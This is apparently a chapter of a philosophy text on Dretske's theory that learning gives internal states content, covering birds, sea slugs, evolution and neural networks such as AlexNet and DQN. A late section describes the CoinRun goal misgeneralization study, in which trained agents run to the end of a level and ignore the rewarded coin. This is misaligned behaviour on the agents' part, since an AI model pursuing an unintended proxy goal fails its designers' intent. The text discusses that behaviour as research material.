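3. It learns this partly because the state indicates that condition.
4. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating the condition.
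5. If the state later occurs without the condition, it misrepresents.

Dretske imagines a friend who announces himself with three quick knocks, a pause, and three more. The pattern carries the information that he has arrived and makes you believe it. The knocking may also frighten a fly, but any equally loud noise would have done that, so the information doesn't explain the fly's reaction. Similarly, a state gets content from learning only if what it indicates helps explain why the system learned to use it.

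Dretske considers a state that has gone through these steps a belief, or at least a simple forerunner of one. In his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he borrows the philosopher F. P. Ramsey's idea that a belief is a map by which we steer. According to Lockery and Stich's *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (1989), the only major difference Dretske sees between a rat's simple beliefs and a person's is that people have more of them, in much richer networks.

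### A bird learns to eat red pellets

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) illustrates the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets.

Suppose someone shows the bird 50 red food pellets and 50 gray stones, one at a time. A state in the bird's visual system, R, comes on for 45 of the pellets and none of the stones. Dretske requires only that there be a pellet whenever R is on, so R indicates pellets in this cage even though it misses five of them. If R also came on for five of the stones, there would be a pellet in only 45 of the 50 cases where R was on, or 90 percent, and by Dretske's definition R would not carry the information that there is a pellet.

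At first R has nothing to do with eating, and the bird pecks at about one object in ten, whatever it is. But each time it pecks at a pellet while R is on, the good taste raises the probability that R will lead to a peck by a fifth of the remaining distance to 1. The probability goes from 0.10 to 0.28, then to 0.42, and after ten rewards it is about 0.90. Another state, G, comes on for stones. Each peck at a stone brings no food and cuts the probability that G will lead to a peck by a fifth, from 0.10 to 0.08 and then to 0.064. After ten such pecks it would be about 0.01.

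R comes to control pecking because it turned on in response to pellets. If it had turned on in response to stones, the same learning process would have weakened its link to pecking. According to Dretske, R therefore has the function of indicating pellets.

Now a child drops a red glass bead into the cage. R comes on and the bird pecks. R's function is to indicate pellets, so it misrepresents the bead as a pellet. If R stays off when there is a pellet, the bird misses a meal, but R does not represent anything falsely. If the bead had been the first thing the bird ever saw, R might have come on in the same way without error, because it would not yet have had the function of indicating pellets.

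Dretske similarly describes a child who learns what a bird is from examples and corrections. Learning produces a state in the child's head that responds to the information that something is a bird. If the child then sees an airplane and says "bird", the airplane has triggered that state, and the child has a false belief.

### Why does the bird peck?

Dretske also wanted content to help explain what a system does. Suppose Fred walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and thinks there is beer in the fridge. Neuroscientists could in principle explain every movement of his legs by tracing electrical signals to his muscles, without mentioning beer. Do his reasons then explain anything?

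Dretske's answer depends on distinguishing two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* sets a process going, while a *structuring cause* explains why a system's parts are connected so that one thing leads to another. Lockery and Stich imagine visiting a friend whose garage door opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The rising temperature is the triggering cause, because it bends a metal strip in a thermostat and closes a circuit. The structuring cause is whatever led the friend to connect the thermostat to the door, perhaps a wish to cool the house, let the dog out or play a joke.

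We can ask both questions about the bird. A pellet triggers R, and R triggers a peck. But R has this effect, and G does not, because pecking brought food when R was on. We could not learn this from the details of the bird's nerves alone. Lockery and Stich point out that a complete description of the circuits would not explain why one rat presses a lever when a light comes on and its identical twin does not. We need to know what happened to each rat to explain the difference.

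An ordinary thermostat also has a structuring cause. An engineer connected its metal strip to the furnace because the strip's curvature indicates the temperature. But the engineer had to know this, whereas R gained control of pecking without anyone knowing what R indicated. I think this is the best reason for calling R's content the bird's own.

Some evidence suggests that animals learn in this way. Lockery and Stich discuss *Aplysia*, a sea slug that withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Each sensory neuron in the siphon responds to touch in a particular place. Experimenters paired activity in one of these neurons with a shock to the tail. Afterwards, that neuron produced a stronger withdrawal, but an unpaired neuron did not. The change was in the connection between the sensory neuron and a motor neuron.

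This was classical conditioning, in which the shock is paired with a stimulus, whereas the bird gets food for something it does. Lockery and Stich argue that both kinds of learning fit Dretske's theory, because in each, the state that gains control is the one that indicates the relevant condition. The mechanism, however, detects only that a neuron was active at about the time of a shock, and touch matters because it normally makes that neuron active.

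### Does content arrive too late?

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, argues that content cannot explain behavior in the way Dretske wants. R represents pellets only once it has the function of indicating them, and it has that function only once it controls pecking. So R's content can't explain how R gained that control. R gained it because it *indicated* pellets, which it did before it represented anything.

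Ludwig presents this as a dilemma. If having content means having gained control because of what one indicated, then content arises only once that control exists and cannot explain it. If having content only means having indicated something in the past, then tree rings and almost everything else have content.

Dretske replied to an earlier version of the paper in 1991, saying that content points to the causally relevant features even if it is not one of them. On this view, saying that the bird pecks because it thinks there is a pellet amounts to saying that R's past connection with pellets explains why R now causes pecking. Ludwig finds this implausible, since we could mention the past connection instead. He seems right that content is not an additional cause. But Dretske can still say that the facts that give R its content also explain why the bird pecks, and that none of them concerns what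 anybody wanted R to mean. That may be enough to make the content the bird's own.

Ludwig also objects that Dretske's account is hard to extend from pecking to human belief. Someone who believes that a colleague has insulted him may shout, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants, so the belief did not come to control any single behavior. Dretske could reply that learning gives the belief a more flexible role, but Ludwig doubts that rewards could create such a role by strengthening links between states and movements.

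Neural networks make this doubt less convincing than it was in 1993. A state in a large network typically combines with other states to affect many outputs, and training adjusts all those connections together, so learning can build flexible roles through small adjustments. It is less clear that each state gets a definite content, because there may be no single condition whose indication explains everything the state does.

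### Dretske's changing view of machines

In the 1983 article, Dretske wrote that even voltmeters, thermometers and radios have traces of intentionality because they carry information. People differ from these devices in how they process and use the information.

Two years later, in *Machines and the mental* (1985), Dretske sounded much less generous to computers. He wrote that even the most sophisticated ones lacked something essential to being a rational agent, whereas he lacked only various skills. Computers manipulate symbols without access to what the symbols mean. If the meaning depends on our purposes, he argued, it must be irrelevant to what the machine is doing. A calculator, for example, adds 2 and 3 the same way whether its owner is counting apples or dollars.

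In response to Dennett's example of a survival robot that protects a sleeper for four centuries, Dretske wrote to him, conceding that we "could (logically) create an artifact that acquired original intentionality", but not one that had it at the moment of creation. The functions that engineers built into the robot would only be assigned functions, however well they predicted its surroundings. But if the robot learned during its first days or years of service, some of its states could then acquire functions of their own. This is compatible with the 1985 argument if that argument only concerns symbols whose meaning people have assigned.

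According to Butlin, *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in connectionist systems, an older name for neural networks, so it is surprising that Dretske (1993) seems to withdraw the concession in *Can intelligence be artificial?*. As Butlin reports it, Dretske argues that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because genuine intelligence must be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning.

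Perhaps Dretske did not change his mind as much as this suggests. "Artificial" could describe the intelligence rather than the machine. If intelligence has to come from learning, engineers can build a robot but can't build intelligence into it. A robot that learned would then be an artifact whose intelligence was not artificial, which is what the letter to Dennett allows. If Dretske instead meant that an artifact can't learn at all, he was wrong, at least in the sense of learning that his theory needs. A state in a robot's network could come to control the robot's arm in much the same way as R came to control the bird's beak.

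*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) raises a different doubt. A system may acquire a new representational state, or a state it already has may become representational. Engineers could therefore build a machine with states "destined" to acquire particular contents. For instance, they might give a robot a pellet detector and a learning rule, knowing that the detector would control its arm by the end of the first day. Dretske could reply that the detector has no content of its own until the robot has learned to use it. But then it is less obvious why that day of learning should matter so much, since the engineers knew its result in advance.

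If machines can satisfy the theory, many already seem to. Butlin argues that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, satisfies it because training caused patterns of activity correlated with pandas to produce the output "panda". (He thinks this makes agency too easy to achieve, and adds a requirement about the kind of learning.) For indication, though, he requires only a correlation between the patterns and pandas. If a pattern sometimes occurred for other animals during training, it would not indicate pandas by Dretske's strict definition. To apply the theory to real networks, we probably have to relax that definition or accept contents that don't quite match categories like "panda".

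### Does a whistle blow?

Fodor objected that the theory needs a sharp line between the period in which a state is acquiring its meaning and the period in which it can be wrong. He doubted that learning ends at such a definite point.

When the red bead arrives after the bird has learned, R misrepresents it as a pellet. But if there had been beads in the cage from the start, R would have indicated "pellet or bead", and pecking at a bead would not have been a mistake. It seems arbitrary that the same response to the same object should help to fix R's meaning during learning but count as an error afterwards.

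*Explaining Behavior*, as Lockery and Stich quote it, suggests that a state acquires its meaning "at the very moment" when the fact that it indicates something becomes relevant to explaining behavior. The state then needs no long practice period without meaning. The bird's first reward raises the link between R and pecking from 0.10 to 0.28 because R indicated a pellet, so R could already misrepresent the next object. Its content might still shift if the surroundings changed and learning continued. That does not seem fatal, since there is no exact moment when a village becomes a town either. But this answer does not explain why earlier beads should affect R's meaning and later ones should not.

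A better answer appeals to the rewards. A bead gives the bird no food, so pecking at one weakens the link between R and pecking. Beads are no part of the reason R controls pecking, whenever they arrive. If only the cases that strengthened the link fix R's meaning, the bird can make mistakes while it is still learning. This also fits how we talk about teaching, since a parent who corrects a child for calling an airplane a bird thinks the child has already made a mistake. However, Dretske would have to relax his definition of indication, because R does not guarantee a pellet in a cage with beads.

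For many machines, learning does have a definite end, because engineers stop changing the weights at some point and put the finished network to use. This hardly helps Dretske, because the network responds to each input in the same way just before the engineers decide to stop and just after. If its states are about anything in their own right, their content should not depend on that decision.

Fodor also pointed out that the theory gives no content to innate states. Dretske accepted this and told Dennett that he did not think there could be innate beliefs, because beliefs explain behavior that an animal has learned. (Dennett thought that if learning could give a state content, natural selection could too.)

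### What exactly did the bird learn?

Lockery and Stich think Dretske's theory has trouble even with simple conditioning. Monarch butterflies taste foul, and a bird that eats one soon learns to avoid them. It also avoids viceroys, a harmless species that looks the same. Suppose the bird has eaten several foul monarchs, one harmless monarch, and a viceroy or two. According to Dretske, the state that now makes it turn away represents whatever it indicated that explains its control over behavior. Only the foul monarchs taught the bird to stay away, so Lockery and Stich conclude that on his theory the state represents foul monarchs and nothing else.

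Lockery and Stich argue that this can't be right. They consider a rat that, when a light is on, gets food for only some of its lever presses. If pressing would bring food on 60 flashes out of 100 (another fictional number), then by the same reasoning the rat's internal state represents only those 60. But the rat can't tell them from the other 40, and it presses for those too. Surely it has learned about the light. Yet if a state represents everything that sets it off, the bird's state represents both monarchs and viceroys, and they think it could then never be wrong.

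Dretske can reply with his strict definition of indication. The rat's state comes on for all 100 flashes, so it makes food only 60 percent probable and doesn't indicate rewarded flashes. It does indicate the light, so it can come to represent the light. The bird's state didn't indicate foul monarchs, because it also came on for harmless ones. But it didn't indicate monarchs either, because it also came on for viceroys. As Stich notes, where both species are common, such a state can only indicate "monarch or viceroy", so the bird makes no mistake when it avoids a viceroy. The bird could still be wrong about something absent during learning, such as a paper butterfly, so Lockery and Stich go too far when they say that the state never misrepresents. But this reply brings back Fodor's question about when learning ends, and Dretske can't combine it with the better answer to Fodor, because that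 answer requires the looser kind of indication.

Stich adds that there may be no fact about what the state indicates. He imagines a species of bird whose range has many viceroys at one end and none at the other. The state indicates "monarch or viceroy" at the first end and just "monarch" at the second, but there is no principled place in between where one becomes the other.

Some conditions always occur together, so even requiring a probability of 1 does not distinguish between them. In Stich's version of the rat's cage, a single switch turns on the light and connects the lever to the food dispenser. The rat's state therefore indicates that the light is on, that the switch is closed, and that pressing the lever will produce food. Stich says he can't tell from his intuitions about functions which of these the state has the function of indicating.

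The bird has the same problem. All the small red things in its cage were pellets, so R indicated "small red thing" as well as "pellet". If R means "small red thing", pecking at the bead was not a mistake. Dretske discussed a similar case in 1983, in which a child learning to recognize water is always looking at something that contains oxygen atoms. He argued that the child has not learned to recognize oxygen, because if we test the child with rust or air, which also contain oxygen, the child will not call them water. But when we test the bird with a bead, it pecks, which seems to show that it did learn "small red thing".

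Dretske would do better to rely on what explains the learning. The bird kept pecking at red things because they were pellets that fed it, and it would not have continued if they had been beads. This is a good reason to prefer "pellet" to "small red thing" as the learned content, although it does not help us choose between "pellet" and "food". Learned content can therefore be real but much less precise than a person's belief that there is beer, and not ale, in the fridge. Lockery and Stich also conclude that Dretske's account is useful for explaining how animals adapt but is a poor model of human belief. Like the bird, a simple learning machine would presumably have real but imprecise content.

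### Does the theory assume what it should explain?

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how any physical system first comes to have states that represent. Wu argues that the leading theories can't explain this because each starts with a system already organized to use representations, which is like using genetic replication to explain how the first replicator appeared. Wu thinks Dretske's account of learning shows the problem especially clearly, since a system can acquire the function of responding to an indicator only if it already has a suitable causal and functional organization.

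Before it can learn, the bird needs a state that correlates with pellets, the ability to peck, and a mechanism that strengthens links when food follows. But none of these has to represent anything. Physiologists can describe how a shock strengthens a connection in *Aplysia* without saying what any neuron is about, and the learning rule of a neural network is just arithmetic. Wu accepts that every theory leaves something unexplained, and objects only when a theory's starting point already includes what the theory is supposed to explain. Dretske's starting point does not seem to include representation.

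Wu replies to appeals to physical mechanisms that the existence of certain physical states doesn't explain why they count as representations. This is true, but Dretske does give a reason, which is that the system came to use those states for what they indicated. The objection that this is not enough for representation would be serious, but it is different from the objection that the theory assumes representation from the start.

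Wu also requires a system's errors to be failures within its own organization, not only to an observer. The bird partly meets this requirement, because a fruitless peck at a bead weakens the link that caused the peck. A network that no longer learns would meet it less easily, unless something else in the network responded to its mistakes.

Engineers also supply a machine's starting organization, including its reward. If they had rewarded a robot for picking up stones, the state that now represents pellets would represent something else or nothing. Dretske said that a device with an assigned function might have meant something else if our purposes had been different, so perhaps the robot's content is assigned as well. But a child who learns what a bird is depends on other people in the same way. A parent who corrected different answers would have taught the child a different concept, and nobody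 concludes that the child's thoughts about birds are really the parent's. The engineers choose what the robot has to detect without choosing which of its states will detect it, and they may never find out which one does.

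## Does learning do anything that evolution or design cannot?

In Dretske's example, a state in a bird's brain came to control pecking during the bird's own life because it indicated pellets. Dennett argues that if learning can give a state content within one life, natural selection can do the same over the life of a species. This *parity argument* is a problem for Dretske, who thought that content can explain what an animal does if learning shaped the behavior, but not if natural selection did.

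### The same process, only slower

Imagine a species of bird that lives on red berries. One bird in a hundred hatches already wired so that red berries trigger an internal state that makes it peck. The rest peck at random. Suppose the wired birds eat better and leave 10 percent more offspring (the numbers are invented). The ratio of wired to unwired birds starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 10 percent each generation. After 50 generations slightly more than half of the birds are wired, and after 100 more than 99 percent are.

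Although no bird in this story learns anything, the wiring spread because the state indicated berries, so the case parallels Dretske's bird. If the state had indicated stones instead, the wired birds would have gone hungry and the wiring would have disappeared. So the state seems to have the function of indicating berries, and a chick that pecks at a red bead on its first day seems to have made a mistake.

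Dennett was comparing learning to evolution long before he argued with Dretske. His 1974 paper *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* argues that some version of the psychologist Edward Thorndike's principle, that animals tend to repeat actions that have had good results, must be true, though many critics of behaviorism considered it discredited. A theory of intelligence can't explain it by appealing to something inside the animal that is already intelligent. One way to avoid this is to generate candidates and keep those that pass a test. Evolution does this with organisms, and conditioning does it with behavior. A brain could also do it with ideas, by testing them internally before the animal acts.

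In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett illustrated this with a series of imaginary creatures. A Darwinian creature has fixed responses and dies if they are bad. A Skinnerian creature, named after the behaviorist B. F. Skinner, tries various responses and repeats the ones that bring rewards. A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, tests its options in its head first, so it can reject a bad one without dying from it. On this view, natural selection produced learning, and learning repeats the same kind of process inside one animal.

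Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, claims that evolutionary and psychological explanations are of the same kind, and attributes much of the apparent difference to time scale. One objection is that selection has no foresight. It can only keep or discard the variations that happen to occur, whereas an engineer can see what a problem requires. Dennett replies that this too is a matter of degree, since some engineers habitually adopt whatever solution occurs to them, and even brilliant ones may not find the right one.

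Not all learning works by trial and error. The toy network that learned to detect flies used the size of its error to calculate which way to change its weights, while mutations occur regardless of whether they would help. Dennett's comparison fits this kind of learning less well. But the parity argument requires only that both processes can preserve a connection because of what a state indicates, not that learning be a form of selection.

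### What the cuckoo doesn't know

Dennett's example of unlearned content is a newly hatched cuckoo. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and almost the first thing the chick does is roll the other eggs out of the nest. Dennett describes it as looking around for them, but cuckoos hatch blind and find the eggs by touch. Cuckoos behave this way because the eggs would otherwise hatch into rivals for the food that the adoptive parents bring, but the chick does not know this and has had no chance to learn it.

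Dennett calls such a reason *free-floating*, because it explains the behavior without the animal representing it. He still thinks the chick's behavior has a meaning for the chick, unless "for the chick" implies that the chick can reflect on it. He puts a cold-blooded murderer who knows just what he is doing and why at the other extreme. Dennett agrees that the difference between the two is vast, but he objects to treating it as all or nothing, with a history of learning as the dividing line.

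Dennett seems right that learning doesn't show an animal what its states mean. Dretske's bird pecks at pellets because they fed it in the past, but it need not understand this any better than a cuckoo understands why it pushes eggs out of the nest. Dennett accuses Dretske of confusing whether a state means something to an animal with whether the animal can recognize that it does. If a conditioned bird can have a meaningful state without recognizing what it means, it is hard to see why a cuckoo could not.

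Parity also implies that evolution gives states no sharper contents than learning does. Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of the learning period and fixes what a state means. The same is true of a species' evolution. The panda's thumb began as a wrist bone, and an innate state that means one thing to an animal could similarly come to mean something else to its descendants in a new environment.

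### Plants, thermostats and poisonous frogs

Dennett (1991) put this question to Dretske in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*. Harmony here is the match between what a state means and what it makes a system do. As Butlin reports the objection, it isn't clear why learning has to establish this match when evolution or a designer could do it.

Dretske answered that reasons explain only learned behavior. In *Machines, plants and animals* (1999), he gave the example of the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change color at the height of summer. Botanists say that it changes color "in order to" attract pollinators. Dretske rejected this description because the plants would change color even if this attracted no pollinators (quoted in Bauer 2007, *Normativity without Artifice*). He held that an agent's thinking has to explain its behavior, and the plant does not think.

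The plant must have some internal state that correlates with the season and triggers the change, just as a thermostat has a state that correlates with low temperature and turns on the heating. Butlin points out that without the learning requirement, both would count as agents on Dretske's theory, and it isn't appealing to say that thought governs their behavior. But he finds this defense of the requirement "simple but unsatisfying". It shows that Dretske needed some further requirement, not that the requirement has to be learning. A newly hatched bird differs from a thermostat in many other ways. Butlin suggests that Dretske could also require agents to have some independence from the information that went into their initial form. This comes close to restating the preference for learning, and Butlin agrees that a full justification would need more.

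Dretske had a better argument in *Explaining Behavior*. Ganson, in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, presents it by comparing two kinds of predator. One eats insects and learns to avoid bright colors after some unpleasant encounters with bees and wasps. The other lives among poison dart frogs, which can be so deadly that no predator gets a second try, so its aversion to bright frogs has to be innate. If the dangerous animals disappear from both places and only harmless mimics remain, bright colors no longer carry the information that something is bad to eat. The innate aversion continues anyway, but the learned one usually fades once the insect-eater has tried a few mimics without harm. Dretske infers that information explains the learned behavior but not the innate behavior, which would be the same without it.

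This contrast is real but less sharp than Dretske needs. Ganson mentions in a note that habits are an exception, because a habitual response continues without further reward. An old bird acting from habit would then be no different from the frog-avoider, although learning surely explains what it does. A neural network is in the same position once its engineers stop changing its weights, since it will respond to bright colors the same way however many mimics it meets. If Dretske replies that it is enough for these systems to have learned in the past, Dennett can ask why the past of a species isn't enough as well.

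The innate aversion can also change, given enough time. Predators that refuse good food will tend to leave fewer offspring than any that eat it. If predators vary in this respect, the aversion should gradually disappear from the population, much as the insect-eater's does after a few meals.

Ganson defends innate representations in a different way. Suppose that 90 of every 100 bright frogs are poisonous, so a predator that avoids them all is right 90 percent of the time. If mimics spread until only 20 in 100 are poisonous, it will be right only 20 percent of the time. The information that the predator's visual state carries has changed, but its eyes, nerves and movements have not. That information must therefore help to explain how *successful* the behavior is, even if it doesn't explain why the behavior occurs. Ganson acknowledges that this changes what needs explaining. It doesn't give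 Dretske the kind of explanation he was looking for, but it may be all that a theory of content needs, since a state that can succeed or fail in guiding behavior is at least a candidate for being right or wrong.

Bauer distinguishes purposive behavior from other behavior by its sensitivity to success and failure. He cites researchers who attribute purposes to pronghorn mothers because the mothers vary their behavior as the threats to their fawns change. One of these researchers denies that killdeer have purposes. Killdeer are birds whose response to predators lacks this flexibility. Moths that learned to ignore a false alarm while still fleeing from bats would also pass Bauer's test. An individual gilia plant would fail because it can't respond to a shortage of pollinators. Bauer doesn't think a goal has to be represented in advance, since a skier constantly shifts weight in response to the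 snow without having an intention for each adjustment.

So Dretske has a reason to treat learning as special. Learning explains what an individual does by what happened to that individual, whereas selection explains it by what happened to its ancestors, and Sober and Neander disagree about whether selection explains it at all. A learned response therefore belongs to the individual in a way that the gilia's change of color does not. But this is no reason to deny that innate states have content. A cuckoo chick that heaves a pebble out of the nest seems to make the same sort of mistake as a bird that pecks at a bead.

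Ordinary design is harder to fit into the parity argument, because the content of a thermostat's state seems to come from the engineer's knowledge of what it indicates. But people can design things without such knowledge. Suppose a tinkerer solders circuit boards together at random and keeps the one that shuts his greenhouse window before it rains. He never finds out which part of the board responds to the coming rain, so his thoughts could not have given that part its content. His method is closer to natural selection, and to how engineers train neural networks, than to the thermostat engineer's method.

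### Does choosing the objective assign the meanings?

The tinkerer did decide that the window should shut before it rains. Engineers similarly choose a *training objective*, the measure of success that training is meant to improve, such as agreement with labels or total reward. One might argue that everything the machine learns is therefore borrowed from them.

The coin detector suggests a way to test this, since giving it a new job was enough to change what its state meant. A network that learns to label photographs of animals might develop a pattern of activity for pandas. If somebody had swapped the labels "panda" and "gibbon" throughout the data before training, the network would still have needed to distinguish the two animals. It would probably have developed much the same pattern for pandas and connected it to the word "gibbon". People decide what the printed word means, but they can't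 make the pattern be about gibbons by changing the word. If a zoo later buys the network to estimate how much bamboo to order, the network's output has a new assigned function, but the pattern is still there because it correlated with pandas during training.

People influenced the pattern by deciding which distinctions would improve the network's score, and it might never have developed if the labels had not distinguished pandas from other bears. But nobody chose a state to stand for pandas. The objection is right that the network's standard of success comes from its engineers, but it doesn't follow that the content of each state does too.

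Millikan describes such cases more exactly in her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. Her example is the chameleon, whose skin contains a mechanism with the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on. She calls this function *relational* because what the mechanism should produce depends on the surroundings. If a chameleon sits on a pattern of green and brown that no chameleon has sat on before, the mechanism should produce that pattern, and the resulting coloring has the function of hiding the animal there. Selection never favored this exact coloring, since it had never occurred. The coloring has a *derived proper function*, which it gets from the mechanism's function and the circumstances.

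This idea helps explain learning because it allows something completely new to have a function. Tax returns are too recent to have shaped human evolution, but natural selection gave people learning mechanisms, and a belief about a tax return can get its function from those mechanisms. The same applies to a trained network, except that its learning procedure got its function from engineers.

"Derived" means something different in "derived proper function" than in "derived intentionality". The chameleon's coloring gets its function from a mechanism, whereas derived intentionality is content that comes from an interpreter. If having a derived proper function made content borrowed, the content of people's learned beliefs would be borrowed too. Dennett would accept that, but anyone who believes that humans have original intentionality needs another reason to deny it to the network.

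The reason might be that the network's functions ultimately come from somebody's intentions, whereas a person's come from natural selection. It is not obvious why this difference should matter. For centuries, farmers have chosen which sheepdogs were good enough to breed, so the dogs' abilities owe a great deal to human purposes. Yet nobody supposes that a sheepdog's perception of a sheep is about the sheep only because a farmer wanted it to be.

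Millikan's account also raises the question of what function learned states have when engineers want a procedure to produce one kind of behavior and it produces another. The states could have the function the engineers intended, or one that depends on what happened in training.

### The coin or the end of the level?

The standard example is a 2022 experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train systems, called agents, to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the obstacles vary, but during training the coin was always at the far right. The agents received a reward for getting the coin and became good at the game.

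The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but they often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent or so of the training levels made the agents noticeably better at going for the coin.

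As a simplified example, suppose a coin is worth 10 points and is at the end of all but 2 percent of the levels, where it is placed randomly. An agent that always heads for the end might still bump into the coin in half of those levels. It would average 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5 = 9.9 points, while an equally skillful agent that seeks the coin would average 10. Training can use this difference of 0.1 points. If the coin is at the end of every level, both agents average 10, so the reward doesn't favor either.

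In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts, Anwar and colleagues (2025) studied this situation mathematically and in simple grid worlds. An agent's *regret* in a level is the difference between the best possible score and its own. In the example, the end-seeking agent's average regret is only 0.1, but its regret is 10 in any level where it misses the coin. They proved that training that nearly maximizes the average score can still leave an agent with the wrong goal, while training that nearly minimizes the worst regret can't, provided some available levels separate the two goals. In their experiments, ordinary training on random levels did produce wrong goals. Methods that search for levels with high regret were more reliable, although they didn't always produce behavior that minimized the worst regret.

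Goal misgeneralization is also a disjunction problem. In the original training, an agent that reached the coin always reached the end of the level too, so its behavior fit "seeks the coin" and "seeks the end of the level" equally well, just as the frog's behavior in its pond fits both "fly" and "small dark thing".

If content depends on what the designers wanted, the agent is a coin-seeker that has gone wrong, because they wanted an agent that gets the coin and wrote the reward accordingly. But this verdict would be the same if the agent had learned to run in circles or stand still, so it shows that the agent has failed but not what it has learned to do.

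Dretske's theory gives a less definite answer. By his strict definition, a state that was active whenever the end was near indicated both the end and the coin, because the two always occurred together in training. We could instead ask what explains the learning, as with the bird. The coin brought the reward, and reaching the end without a coin would have brought nothing, which seems to favor "coin" as the content.

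However, the bird pecked at a bead because it mistook the bead for a pellet, whereas an agent that runs past a coin in plain view has not obviously mistaken anything for a coin. A more plausible learning-based account would distinguish why a response was rewarded from which state came to control it. The response was rewarded because there was a coin, but the state that came to control it may have tracked the end of the level. That state could represent the end correctly even when the coin is elsewhere. On this account, the agent has an unintended goal but need not have a false representation.

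CoinRun is unusually helpful for applying Millikan's distinction between an unsettled past and poor evidence about it, because engineers can, in principle, record every level, action and reward. If the complete record doesn't favor one description over the other, missing evidence can't be the reason. This supports Dennett's claim that some questions about function have no answer, and also Millikan's claim that the uncertainty is local, since nothing in the record suggests that the agents were seeking enemies.

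Dennett would ask which description best predicts what the agent does. While the coin was always at the end, both descriptions predicted the same moves. Once the researchers moved it, "seeks the end of the level" usually predicted better. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) offers a stricter test, the *unity condition*. We may attribute a goal only if it unifies behavior that would otherwise have nothing in common. If an animal always makes the same movement in response to the same chemical, a link between stimulus and response explains its behavior, and there is no reason to mention what it wants. But if it gets food in many ways across different situations, the description "gets food" captures a pattern that a list of stimuli and movements would miss.

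Bennett also uses the condition to decide between goals. A monkey's warning cry might be meant to make its companions believe that a leopard is nearby, or just to make them climb trees. To decide, we need cases in which the cry is apt to produce the belief but not the climbing. Since monkeys can't tell us what they believe, Bennett looks for various kinds of behavior that would make sense if a leopard were near. Moving the coin provides the corresponding cases for CoinRun. The agents jump, wait and dodge in different ways in different levels, and when the coin is elsewhere, what these movements have in common is that they tend to bring the agent to the end of the level. An agent that only held down the "right" button would not meet the condition, even if it reached the end of an easy level.

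In Dennett's "glug" example, nothing in the speakers' dispositions settled what the word meant. The trained agents, by contrast, were already disposed to run past a misplaced coin before anyone tested them with one. Dennett can therefore say that "seeks the end of the level" was the better description even then. He would also expect the problem to arise again with finer distinctions. The agents might be seeking the end of the level, the last wall, or the point farthest to the right, and researchers would have to build new levels to find out which. At some point the agents may have no disposition that favors one description over another, and then Dennett would say that there is nothing left to discover.

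The engineers chose the coin as the objective, but the agents headed for the end of the level, so that choice evidently did not settle what the agents would pursue. That alone doesn't give the agents content of their own, since a badly made clock also departs from its maker's wishes. But a slow clock does nothing to stay slow, whereas the agents got past obstacles and enemies on their way to a place nobody had told them to reach.

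## Does the kind of learning matter?

We naturally describe the CoinRun agents as trying to reach the end of the level. We wouldn't normally say that a network that labels photographs is trying to do anything, though it also learns, and on Dretske's theory its learning gives it content in much the same way. Butlin thinks this difference between the two systems is real and comes from how they learn. He uses the difference in learning to explain what makes something an *agent*, by which he means a system that acts in pursuit of goals. He is interested only in the most basic kind of agency, and sets aside the plans, emotions and self-reflection of human agents.

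Butlin starts from the idea that what an agent does can go well or badly. A glacier carves valleys, but no standard makes one valley a success and another a failure. A heart has such a standard, since it can pump well or badly, but it is not an agent. Having a function is therefore not enough for agency, and Butlin needs to say what else an agent has.

### A classifier and a game player

Butlin's main example of a system that learns without being an agent is AlexNet, the image classifier with the panda pattern, which was trained by supervised learning to sort images into 1,000 categories. AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions, so Dretske's theory implies that it acts whenever it labels a panda. Butlin disagrees because, in his view, AlexNet performs a function, as the heart does, without pursuing a goal.

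He contrasts it with DQN ("Deep Q-Network"), a neural network that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do. DQN used reinforcement learning, with the game score as its reward. Its inputs were the pixels on the screen, and its outputs were moves such as pressing the joystick button. Engineers trained it separately on each game, and it lost the ability to play one when it learned another.

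AlexNet's feedback gave it the right answer for each image. DQN's feedback was only the latest change in the score, which can be misleading because a move that scores nothing may be the only way to reach the part of the game where the points are. DQN's moves also affected what appeared on the screen next, whereas AlexNet's answers had no effect on which image it saw next. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes demonstration software for reinforcement learning, explains that the actions of such a system help determine what it can observe and therefore learn.

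### Passing credit back

DQN learns to estimate a quantity called Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on playing. It chooses the action with the highest estimate. Nobody tells it the true values, so it has to compare each estimate with what happens next. The gap between the two is the *temporal difference error*:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

- **R** is the reward that the system has just received.
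- **γ** (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
- **Q(s′, a′)** is the estimated value of the best action, a′, in the new state, s′.
- **Q(s, a)** is the old estimate for the action just taken, which the system will now correct.

Suppose a game contains a key to a treasure room. Picking up the key scores nothing, and the system values it at 2. Once it has the key, its best action is to open the door, which it values at 10 because the door has led to treasure before. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. The system then raises the old estimate by a fraction of the error, called the *learning rate*. With a learning rate of 0.5, the new value is 2 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.5.

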